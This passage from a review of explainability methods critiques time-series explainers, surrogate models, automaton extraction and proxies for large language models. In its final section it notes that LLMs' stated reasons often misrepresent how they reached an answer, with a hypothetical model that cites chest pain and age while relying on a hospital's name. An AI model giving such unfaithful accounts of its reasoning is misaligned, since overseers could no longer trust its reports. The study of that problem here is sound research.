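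They also credit TimeX++ with highlighting rainfall and open gates, which makes sense to a hydrologist. But they label a week as a flood week if the level at that station exceeds its 95th percentile at any time during the week, and that level is one of the classifier's 13 inputs, so one input determines the label. The classifier may also use the other inputs, but their importance in real floods isn't evidence that it does.

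### Tests by other researchers

*ShapeX* compares the explainers on new synthetic data, in which short patterns called motifs determine the class. The motifs in MCC-E are no taller than the background, while those in MCC-H stand out. The ShapeX method cuts a series into segments that match learned shapes, then calculates a Shapley value for each segment by querying f with other segments removed and the gaps filled with straight lines. The original model is again a transformer.

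| Explainer | Model it relies on | AUPRC, MCC-E | AUPRC, MCC-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Original | 0.3630 | 0.4363 |
| TimeX | Proxy | 0.3691 | 0.4436 |
| TimeX++ | Original | 0.3676 | 0.6393 |
| ShapeX | Original | 0.6407 | 0.8113 |

On MCC-E, integrated gradients, TimeX and TimeX++ score within 0.01 of one another, so neither the proxy nor the generated inputs made a visible difference. TimeX++ scores higher than TimeX only when the motifs are tall. *ShapeX* suggests that both explainers tend to mark unusually large readings as important even when they are not.

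ShapeX wins both tests, but its ablation on ECG shows that little of its score there comes from how it treats f. Replacing the straight lines with zeros lowers its AUPRC only from 0.7225 to 0.7085. Another version skips the segments and uses the shape-matching scores directly as the attribution map. As the paper describes them, those scores come from training on the true labels, without f. This version still reaches 0.6975, which is 97 per cent of the full score and more than TimeX++ achieves, so here too a high score on ECG hardly depends on f.

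*ShapeX* also lists ECG scores for TimeX and TimeX++, but they match the earlier figures to four decimals. TimeX++'s often-quoted lead on this dataset appears to rest on one measurement of each explainer, made by its own developers.

Oublal and colleagues find that the two explainers score almost the same on ETTh1, a record of transformer temperatures and power loads. TimeX has an AUPRC of 0.702 and TimeX++ has 0.719, with margins of error of about 0.05. In the same table, TimeX++ leads by only 0.01 to 0.02 in each of five shifts to other data, such as training on weather and testing on energy. Computing AUPRC requires a known correct explanation, though, and it is hard to see what that would be for a real temperature forecast.

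### A faithfulness score with no fixed scale

The gap is much larger on the measure that Oublal and colleagues call faithfulness. On ECG, TimeX scores 1.10 and TimeX++ 1.65. As a formula, the score is

F = ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖²

where x⁻ is the series without the components that the explainer marks as relevant. In TimeSAE these are concepts. TimeX and TimeX++ have no concepts, so their scores presumably come from removing readings, with the usual difficulty over fillers.

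A high score means the removal changed the output a lot, but the explainer may have removed either a small, well-chosen part or most of the series. For TimeSAE, the score also includes any error in rebuilding the series, because the formula compares the altered version with the real series instead of the rebuilt one. A poor decoder could therefore raise the score by itself.

The scale of F is also unclear. TimeSAE scores 2.15 on PAM, a classification task, but F could not exceed 2 if f returned probabilities, because 2 is the squared distance between two predictions that are each certain of a different class. The outputs must therefore be on another scale, perhaps the raw scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities. Doubling all of those raw scores would quadruple F without changing any predicted class.

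Some entries are also hard to reconcile. On ETTh1, TimeX scores 1.71 in one table and 1.35 in another, while TimeX++ scores 1.78 and 1.75, so the gap between them is 0.07 in the first table and 0.40 in the second. TimeSAE scores exactly 2.12 in both, so a difference in the original models probably doesn't explain the change. Its ablation also gives 2.12 for FreqShapes. The ECG dataset seems to differ from the earlier one of the same name, since the appendix lists 3,000 traces of 140 steps and Queen and colleagues' work has 92,511 traces of 360 steps. The faithfulness scores therefore can't confirm the earlier AUPRC results on ECG.

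### When effects cancel out

Jang and colleagues, who developed TIMING, object to the usual tests for a different reason. Many occlusion tests remove the top-scoring readings together and measure the total change in the prediction. But some readings raise the predicted probability and others lower it, so their effects can cancel. Suppose f gives a trace a 0.7 probability of being abnormal. Removing reading A lowers this to 0.5, and then removing reading B raises it back to 0.7. The total change is zero, so the map scores badly even though it identifies two influential readings.

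Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference, is the running total from TIMING's ablation, which counts both changes:

|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.4

A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, starts with the least important readings, and a smaller total is better. Ordinary integrated gradients outperformed more recent explainers on these measures, and TIMING did slightly better than integrated gradients.

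The criticism is right, and it applies to any test that rewards only evidence for the predicted class. But the new measures still depend on fillers, because every removal gives f another altered series. A map can get a high total if those series make the output swing back and forth arbitrarily.

Rankings can change with the measure. Integrated gradients does well by the standards of Jang and colleagues but comes last of eleven methods on the faithfulness score of Oublal and colleagues, with 0.92 on ECG. TIMING scores 1.67 there, level with TimeX++. Integrated gradients and TIMING both work on the original model, yet their scores differ by 0.75, more than the 0.55 between TimeX and TimeX++. Researchers also found in 2026 that small changes to a series can alter the model's prediction while leaving the explanation almost the same, so a stable, sensible-looking explanation may not reflect how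 the model makes its prediction.

### Separating the model from the method

TimeX++ has better published results overall, but they don't show that keeping the original model is the reason, because the two explainers also differ in how they fill the gaps and in their training losses.

An experiment could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the filling by comparing four versions that share the same trained classifier, mask generator and prediction loss.

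| | Gaps filled with noise | Series from a generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy judges the mask** | Close to TimeX | Untested |
| **Original judges the mask** | Untested | Close to TimeX++ |

If the original model did better with both kinds of input, that would be good evidence for keeping it. If the generated series did better with both models, TimeX++'s lead would come from its inputs, and a proxy might benefit from them just as much. Queen et al. and Liu et al. ran many ablations, but none that changed only the model.

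The experiment would also need a better way to score the maps than agreement with a planted signal. Oublal and colleagues used a promising approach to check TimeSAE's estimates. In synthetic data, they changed one of the factors that generate a series, such as the shape or frequency of its pattern, then generated the new series and recorded how f's output changed. This tests the estimates against f itself, on inputs that resemble its training data because they come from the same process. Across 200 such changes on FreqShapes, TimeSAE's ranking of the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking.

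This shows which factors f responds to, but not which of five identical spikes it relied on. To find out, researchers could replace one spike at a time with new background noise from the same generator and compare the change in f's output with the map. A series missing one spike would be slightly unusual, but much less so than one full of zeros.

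## When can a simple, readable model stand in for the original?

TimeX's proxy is about as hard to read as the classifier it imitates. Many other explainers train a proxy that a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that the proxy is the explanation. But a simple model usually can't reproduce everything a large network does, so someone has to choose the inputs on which it should match the network.

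### Global and local proxies

Burkart and Huber express the fitting problem in one formula. With f for the original model and w for the proxy, the best proxy is

w* = argmin over w in I of (1/|X|) · Σ S( w(x), f(x) ), summed over all x in X

Here, I is the set of models simple enough to read, X is a set of inputs, and S measures the error, for example as a squared difference. The true labels don't appear, because the proxy learns from f's outputs. For a global proxy, X is the training data or a representative sample of it. For a local proxy, X contains only inputs close to the one whose prediction needs explaining.

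The choice of X can change the explanation completely. Suppose f scores a heart trace as |h|, where h is how far the heart rate is above (positive) or below (negative) normal, in units of ten beats per minute. One patient has h = 1. The proxy is a straight line, and the traces in X are spread evenly over some range of h.

| Range of h in X | Slope of the best line | What a reader would conclude |
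|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | A faster heart raises the score |
| −2 to 4 | 0.48 | A faster heart raises the score, but only half as much |
| −4 to 4 | 0 | Heart rate makes no difference |

Each of the three lines is the best fit for its own inputs, but only the first describes f near this patient. The third, a global proxy, makes the only thing f uses look unimportant.

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that explainers differ considerably in how they choose X. LIME, one of the best-known local methods, adds random noise to the input and gives nearby samples more weight. GSLS finds the nearest input that f puts in a different class and samples around it. KernelSHAP holds some of the inputs fixed and averages over the others. LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same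 prediction. Poyiadzi and colleagues blame the methods' vague aims, since all are meant to "explain a prediction" but each extracts different information from f.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

The best-known attack on proxies is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original, which nobody would then need, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If a proxy agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and users who can't tell which ones have no reason to trust either model.

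This argument is strongest against global proxies, because a readable model that matched f on every input could replace it. A local proxy can be exactly right in one region and useless elsewhere. In the heart-rate example, the line with a slope of 1 matches f for every h above zero, but a hospital would still need f for slow hearts. Many neural networks are also made of linear pieces, so a straight-line proxy can in principle match such a network exactly within one piece.

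Users can also catch some of the errors while f is available, by running both models on the same trace and discarding the explanation if the outputs differ.

Rudin's more serious objection is that this check fails when the two models' outputs agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear proxy to COMPAS, found that the proxy depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a proxy could predict COMPAS's scores from race even if COMPAS never received it. The two identical electrode channels led to the same error, and a better fit would not have helped in that case.

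Rudin would rename such proxies "summaries of predictions" and, for high-stakes decisions, use a readable model from the start. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A readable model is the best solution wherever it is accurate enough, as Rudin finds it usually is for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of convictions. The case for readable models is weaker for raw sequences, where a single value, such as one reading in a heart trace, means little by itself.

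Some philosophers defend approximate explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can give doctors a working understanding of a model without copying its reasoning. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, highlighting regions of X-rays made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.

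*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts simplified explanations, like those used in science, provided that users know where they depart from the truth. A physicist who ignores friction knows what the simplification leaves out, but a doctor reading a proxy's three rules usually doesn't know where they depart from the original model unless someone has measured where the two disagree.

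### Proxies for forecasts

Zhao and Ma (2025) reply to Rudin in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* that fidelity is "quantifiable and verifiable", so high fidelity is achievable. They explain AutoGluon, which combines statistical methods and neural networks into one forecast. No single explainer suits all its parts, and their attempt to explain the combination directly, by shuffling its inputs, gave unstable results.

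In one example, the proxy is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It learns to reproduce AutoGluon's forecasts from features such as the day of the week, recent averages and the trend. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values in tree models, then divides each forecast among the features. Nobody would read all the trees, so this proxy is readable only with TreeSHAP.

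Series of very different sizes need rescaling first. Zhao and Ma give three example items with average weekly sales of 1,180, 117 and 12. Shapley values start from the average forecast, which is about 436 in this example, so the smallest item's features would have to account for a drop of about 424 that only reflects its size. Subtracting each item's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes this problem.

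Zhao and Ma tested the method on 28-day forecasts of daily sales from 70 departments in Walmart stores. The proxy's forecasts were close to AutoGluon's. To check the explanations, they used feature injection, which adds an artificial feature with a known effect. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 lowers its demand from 102 units to 92. They retrained the proxy on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between the Shapley values for price and the known effects, where 1 would be perfect.

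The planted-effect test is a good check of LightGBM and TreeSHAP, but a weak answer to Rudin, who asks whether the proxy uses the same features as the original. As described, the test involves retraining only the proxy, so it shows that the explainer can recover an effect planted in the proxy's training data. To answer Rudin, one would also train AutoGluon on the altered data, change the price in its input, and compare the change in its forecast with the proxy's explanation. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every Shapley value would leave the correlation at 0.961.

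The choice of series probably also helped. Zhao and Ma scored how regular each series' patterns are and compared the score with that of pure noise. Of the 70 department series, 66 were more regular than noise, but only 496 of the 3,049 individual product series were. Fidelity fell sharply for series close to noise, so a proxy is likely to be less faithful for single products.

When the proxy's forecast differs from AutoGluon's, Zhao and Ma offer an optional correction that multiplies all the Shapley values by the same factor. Suppose the average forecast is 100, the proxy predicts 110 and AutoGluon predicts 130. If the proxy's Shapley values are +15 for a promotion and −5 for the weekday, tripling them gives +45 and −15, which add up to 30, the difference between AutoGluon's forecast and the average. But nothing shows that the promotion added 45 to AutoGluon's forecast. Zhao and Ma call the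 correction a patch without theoretical support. It also hides the difference between the two forecasts, which the user ought to see.

Even a perfect explanation of a forecast would not show how shoppers respond to prices. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about the world.

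A forecasting proxy also needs many forecasts to learn from, but running a forecaster once at the end of a series produces only one set. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) produces more by backtesting, which means forecasting dates that have already passed. With 36 months of sales and a three-month horizon, the forecaster might use months 1 to 24 to predict months 25 to 27, then months 1 to 27 to predict months 28 to 30, and so on. Four rounds give 12 monthly forecasts. The proxy, another sum of decision trees, learns to predict these forecasts from features such as last year's sales, recent maximums and holidays.

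For classical methods such as exponential smoothing, Raykar and colleagues refit the forecaster in every round. The proxy therefore imitates several fitted versions of the forecaster, and explains the forecasting method better than it explains any one version. Most machine-learning forecasters need no refitting because a single model, trained beforehand on all the data, makes every forecast. But that model's training data include the months it is predicting, so its backtested forecasts may differ from those it makes for the future.

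### Turning a network into a finite automaton

For sequences of symbols, a readable proxy can sometimes match the original model exactly. One such proxy is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the final state determines whether it accepts the string. A recurrent neural network also updates a state after each symbol, but its state is a long list of numbers.

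In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) build an automaton by running the trained network on selected strings. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

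Suppose a network reads 1 for a normal heartbeat and 0 for a missed one, and accepts a recording unless it contains two missed beats in a row. L* begins by testing the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* first proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The string 00 is a counterexample, because the network rejects it.

The counterexample shows that the empty string and 0 must lead to different states. The network accepts both, but if one more 0 is added to each, it rejects only the second. L* now records two results for each string.

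| String | Accepted? | Accepted after one more 0? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | A |
| 0 | Yes | No | B |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 00 | No | No | C |
| 01 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 000 | No | No | C |
| 001 | No | No | C |

Strings with the same results share a state. In state A, the last beat was normal or the recording has just begun. A missed beat leads from A to B. From B, a normal beat leads back to A, and a second missed beat leads to C, which the automaton never leaves. These three states describe the network's behaviour on recordings of every length.

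The hard part is finding counterexamples, because nobody can try every string. Random strings are a poor test. Only 17,711 of the 1,048,576 possible recordings with 20 beats avoid two missed beats in a row, so an automaton that rejected every recording would have high fidelity, agreeing with the network on 98.3 per cent of them, even though it contained nothing of the rule.

Weiss and colleagues use the network's internal states to guide their search for counterexamples. They divide the possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. When this automaton disagrees with the one L* produced about a string, the researchers run the network on that string. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher automaton was wrong, they split a region and continue. The search ends when the two automata agree, but this doesn't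 prove that either matches the network.

On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. A harder test used strings of letters with balanced parentheses. After 400 seconds, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, compared with 87 and 94 per cent when the counterexamples came from random strings. But they checked the balance correctly only to a nesting depth of 8, although the training strings went down to 11. No finite automaton can check it at every depth, because it would need a new state for each level.

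The search also exposed faults in the networks. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Extraction from this network failed. After 178 seconds, the proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. A small automaton can stand in for a network only if the network has learned something simple, which this one evidently had not.

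Later work extends the idea to transformers, which don't update a state from symbol to symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracts the automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the automaton then reflects the intermediate network's states, which makes it a proxy of a proxy. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output. For six simple languages, they recovered the exact target in 17 of 18 runs. On a seventh, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, the transformer failed on sequences longer than those in its training. Near the end of long sequences, the extracted machine agreed with the transformer only 49.6 per cent of the time.

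Heart traces are also difficult because their readings are numbers, so the alphabet is effectively infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles such inputs with a more general kind of automaton. The method learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, which makes it easier to apply, but it does not search for counterexamples.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

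The parentheses test suggests that a proxy can match the original on familiar inputs and fail on more deeply nested ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by training small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, as in ( [ ] ), nested at most ten levels deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

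Rather than training a separate proxy, one study simplified the part of a bracket-trained transformer that determines which earlier brackets it attends to. The study reduced that part's internal representations to the few dimensions in which they varied most, which researchers often plot to work out what a model is doing. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data.

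On new patterns, the original model still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues found that the main dimensions captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. Those facts were usually enough for familiar strings, but the original relied on finer distinctions for new ones. Simplification can remove a feature that varies little in the training data but determines the answer on new data.

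Another simplification, which made the model attend to just one earlier bracket at a time, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handled it.

The effect also appeared when Friedman and colleagues took models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a component that copies earlier words reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. So the gap depends on the task as well as on how different the data is from the training data. The models were small,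 and each experiment simplified only one component.

### Fidelity near the explained input

A local proxy can fail much closer to home. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement between a proxy w and the original f as

D(w, f) = average of ( w(x) − f(x) )²

over a stated set of inputs. This number is hard to judge alone, because a proxy for a nearly constant model would have a low D without much effort. Target-Model Skill therefore compares the proxy with a simple reference predictor, r:

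TMS = 1 − D(w, f) / D(r, f)

A skill score of 1 means the proxy agrees perfectly with f, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. If the reference has a disagreement of 0.20 and the proxy 0.05, the skill score is 0.75.

Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points and chose 50 points where it gave the two half-moons nearly equal probability. For each one, he fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, to 3,000 random points nearby and tested it on 4,500 others. He compared these models with a baseline that always predicted the network's average probability.

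| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the point that the proxy was meant to explain, its disagreement with the network was twice the overall level, and its skill was about a third of its overall skill. At the explained points, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the proxy's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The overall score does not show this because few test points lie nearby.

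The test was hard because the explained points lay on the boundary between the classes, the random points covered much of the data, and the fit, unlike LIME's, gave no extra weight to nearby points. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about local proxies in general, but the averaging problem is real and should be worse for sequences. If the same random noise were added to each of ten readings instead of two coordinates, fewer than two samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the original trace, so a score averaged over the samples would contain practically no information about the trace itself.

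Good local fidelity doesn't determine the explanation either, because proxies that imitate the model about equally well can produce different explanations of its predictions. In a second experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions from census data and varied how he drew the nearby samples. Shuffling the features among the samples changed the most important feature in 20.4 per cent of the explanations, compared with 8 per cent when he drew a new sample. The squared disagreement between proxy and model hardly changed, from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Burger's experiments used only synthetic and tabular data, and nobody has yet repeated them on time series.

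### Letting the original decide

Researchers can also use a readable proxy to suggest explanations, then check them against the original model. *MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to find counterfactuals for time series.

MASCOTS translates segments of each series into short words made of the symbols 0, 1 and 2, for low, medium and high. The word 2-1-0-0, for example, describes a segment that falls from high to low and stays there. The proxy learns to predict f's output from how often each word occurs. Although the words are readable, the proxy itself is not, because it is a small neural network. Shapley values show which words most affect its predictions.

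The search then repeats four steps:

1. Find the word in the series that most supports the current class, according to the proxy.
2. Find a word that counts most against that class, with an optional penalty for words that look very different.
3. Change the segment so that it matches the second word.
4. Run f on the altered series and stop if the predicted class has changed.

If the original model, f, still predicts the same class, the search continues from the altered series, for up to 20 rounds. In one example, f classified a heart trace as abnormal. MASCOTS first changed readings 10 to 25, which barely affected f's prediction. It then changed readings 30 to 37, and f classified the trace as normal. Here f was a hybrid classifier without usable gradients, so many other explainers would not work on it.

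A bad proxy can do only limited harm, because it guides the search while f determines whether the class has changed. If the proxy is wrong about which words matter, the search takes longer or finds nothing, but it can't falsely report a change of class.

On six single-channel datasets, the proxy agreed with f on 93 per cent of the series on average, but MASCOTS changed f's prediction for fewer than half of them. This may be partly because the proxy was trained on recorded series but used to guide a search through altered ones. The limit on rounds or the rough translation between words and readings may also have contributed. Successful searches usually took no more than about three changes and left roughly 65 to 71 per cent of the readings unchanged.

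Checking an altered series with the original model f brings back the out-of-distribution problem. MASCOTS reduces the risk by inserting only patterns that occur in real series, but a real pattern can still be in the wrong place in a heartbeat. If f's predicted class changes, that shows how f responds to the altered trace, but a cardiologist would still have to judge whether a patient could produce it.

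## How does the choice look for large language models?

The heart classifiers and sales forecasters discussed so far are small enough to run thousands of times at little cost. A large language model (LLM) such as GPT-4o usually runs on a company's servers, where users pay for every prompt and can't see the weights. An explainer that only queries the original may be too expensive, and nobody outside the company can use a method like TimeX, which copies the original's weights.

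Researchers have built proxies for LLMs. Some imitate only the model's answers, which outsiders can collect. Others imitate the steps inside the network, which requires full access to it.

### A cheap model in place of an expensive one

LIME and KernelSHAP explain an LLM's answer by deleting words from the prompt at random, recording the new answers and fitting a weighted sum to them. The weights show which words mattered. One explanation takes about 1,000 altered prompts, so 50 explanations take 50,000. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, put the bill for GPT-4o at more than $100. (They are a different team from the developers of TimeX++.)

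To address this, they send the altered prompts to a small open model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and use the resulting weights to explain GPT-4o's answer. This relies on earlier evidence that different LLMs often behave alike. It also involves two successive proxies, since Qwen stands in for GPT-4o and the weighted sum stands in for Qwen.

A two-stage check decides when this is safe. The first stage runs once for each task, on a sample of prompts to which both models give the same answer. LIME explains each answer twice, once by querying Qwen and once by querying GPT-4o. Both explanations then have to predict GPT-4o's answers to the altered prompts, and the share they get right is their fidelity, q. The score for one prompt is

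d = q(explanation from Qwen) − 0.9 · q(explanation from GPT-4o)

The value d is positive if Qwen's explanation has more than 90 per cent of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own. After each prompt, the procedure computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of d. It accepts Qwen if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise it samples another prompt, up to a total of 50, and rejects Qwen if the interval still includes zero at that point.

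In this made-up run, GPT-4o's own explanations always have a fidelity of 0.90, so Qwen's have to beat 0.81 on average.

| Prompt | Fidelity of Qwen's explanation | d | Interval for the average of d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.05 | None yet | Continue |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −0.29 to 0.34 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.13 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 | Continue |
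| 5 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.08 | Accept |

The second stage runs on every new prompt. If Qwen and GPT-4o answer the unaltered prompt differently, the explainer computes the explanation from GPT-4o instead of Qwen.

The first stage checks the interval repeatedly, and each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run, so the real error rate is higher than that of a single test. This did little harm in the experiments, where an average of 98.9 per cent of the accepted proxies met the 90 per cent standard. The first stage is also expensive, because each sampled prompt needs a full explanation from GPT-4o. On a task with only 50 prompts, using a proxy would save nothing if this stage ran to its limit.

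On larger tasks, Liu and colleagues report average savings of 90.5 per cent for GPT-4o, which matches their figures for small models that run on the user's own hardware and count as free. At the providers' prices, the best small models saved about 87 per cent. Savings were lowest on MMLU, a set of exam questions, probably because the models disagreed more often there.

### What "over 90 per cent fidelity" means

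The paper's main fidelity figure is also a ratio. It compares Qwen's explanations with GPT-4o's own, which are imperfect too. The table shows how often LIME's explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts.

| Task | Explanation from Qwen 7B | Explanation from GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% |
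| Full film reviews | 70.9% | 78.4% | 90% |
| Fake news | 78.3% | 84.0% | 93% |

High-school chemistry was much harder, and the results there show how much depends on the second stage of the check.

| Model that LIME queried | All chemistry questions | Only questions where it agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 49.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o itself | 80.4% | 80.4% |

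Qwen 7B's explanations reach 91 per cent of GPT-4o's fidelity with the second stage, but would fall far short of the standard without it. The half-billion-parameter model does almost as well once the questions are filtered, and the margins of error, at 4 to 6 points, are as large as the difference. Perhaps many altered prompts leave GPT-4o's answer unchanged, in which case an explanation that always predicted the original answer, whatever the words, would also score well. Computing Burger's skill score, which compares a proxy with a simple reference predictor, would settle this.

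Tests that measure the effect on GPT-4o itself are more convincing. Prompts often include solved examples, and Liu and colleagues removed those that an explanation rated least important, while GPT-4o kept at least 90 per cent of its performance. On chemistry, explanations from small Qwen models let them remove 41 per cent of the examples, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o's own explanations and 29 per cent for random deletion. Liu and colleagues also added misleading examples to prompts about film reviews until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80 per cent. Deleting the examples that the small models' explanations rated as harmful brought it back to 94.0 per cent, compared with 94.2 per cent for GPT-4o's own explanations.

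As in MASCOTS, the proxy only suggests what to change, and the original model's performance reveals a bad suggestion. The check gives less protection to someone who wants to know why GPT-4o gave a particular answer, because its first stage covers only the average over a task and its second compares only answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models and found much more agreement on answers than on which sentences mattered.

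### Readable proxies for an LLM's answers

Qwen is no easier to interpret than GPT-4o. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) train a proxy that a person can at least partly follow. Their method, ProtoSurE, splits a text into sentences and compares each with a set of prototypes, learned points that each represent a typical kind of sentence. The training sentence closest to a prototype serves as its description. In the paper's example, an LLM has classified a hotel review as positive.

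| Sentence is about | Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spotless room | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A good breakfast | Food | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The contributions total 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative", so the proxy gives the same answer as the LLM. The proxy is trained on the LLM's answers and needs no true labels. On hotel reviews, 128 training texts were enough for 96.5 per cent agreement with one of the Llama models.

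Average agreement was 89.6 per cent across four open models and four datasets. It ranged from about 70 per cent for a small Llama model on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, to nearly 99 per cent for a Qwen model on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE also uses a score for each word, computed from the LLM's gradients, which outsiders can't obtain for a closed model. Removing these scores lowers agreement by less than one percentage point.

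The ProtoSurE paper treats this agreement as part of faithfulness, but it also tests the explanations on the LLM itself. Removing the sentences that ProtoSurE rated highest lowered the LLM's probability for its answer by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.14 for the best competing method. On GPT-4o-mini the drop was only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini's own account of its reasons. ProtoSurE still came first, but this suggests that none of the explainers found sentences that the answer depended on. The reviews may also have repeated the same point, so that removing one sentence changed little.

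ProtoSurE can't represent reasons that depend on a combination of sentences, because it scores each sentence separately and adds the results. For example, a review might begin with either "The brochure promised a quiet hotel" or "The brochure warned of a noisy hotel", and continue with either "It was right" or "It was wrong". Whether the second sentence praises or criticizes the hotel depends on the first.

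| | "It was right" | "It was wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **Promised quiet** | Positive | Negative |
| **Warned of noise** | Negative | Positive |

No set of sentence scores fits this table. The two positive reviews together contain each of the four sentences once, and so do the two negative reviews. The same four scores would therefore have to add up to more than zero for the positive reviews and less than zero for the negative ones. An LLM can still classify all four reviews correctly. Wei and colleagues also found that explanations generally improved with more prototypes, and they tried up to 4,000, far more than anyone would read.

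### Testing a model's stated reasons

An LLM can also explain itself in words, but earlier research has found that such explanations often misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) use the stated reasons as inputs to a proxy instead of assuming they are accurate.

Their method asks the LLM to classify a text, report a probability and list its reasons with a weight for each. For a film review, the reasons might be the acting, the humour and the plot. LAMP repeats the request ten times, condenses the answers to five reasons, and changes their weights slightly at random. It then sends the new weights back with the same review and asks for a new probability. After many rounds, it fits a straight-line model:

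probability = β₁ · weight of reason 1 + … + β₅ · weight of reason 5

A large β means that the reported probability responds strongly to the weight of that reason.

The fit is loose. Across four LLMs and three datasets, average R² was between 0.16 and 0.42, so most of the variation in the probabilities remained unexplained. Chen and colleagues argue that when a model is nearly certain, its probability hardly changes, leaving little variation to explain. This is plausible, and they found better fits for less certain answers.

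They also had an LLM rewrite each text to match the changed weights, to test whether the proxy could predict the original model's probability for the new version. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, the mean squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.173 for always guessing 0.5. SHAP did slightly better on this test, at 0.026, but worse on most others. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, predicting the same probability as for the original text. This baseline could be hard to beat because the rewritten texts remain close in meaning to the originals.

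LAMP can reveal whether a model's stated reasons fit its reported probabilities, but it can't reveal an unstated reason. Suppose an LLM's diagnosis depends on the name of the hospital in the patient's file, but it lists chest pain and age as its reasons. If told to give chest pain more weight, the LLM may well report a higher probability of heart disease. The proxy would then fit well without including the hospital's name. Chen and colleagues warn that the linear model "should not be used to explain the underlying mechanisms".

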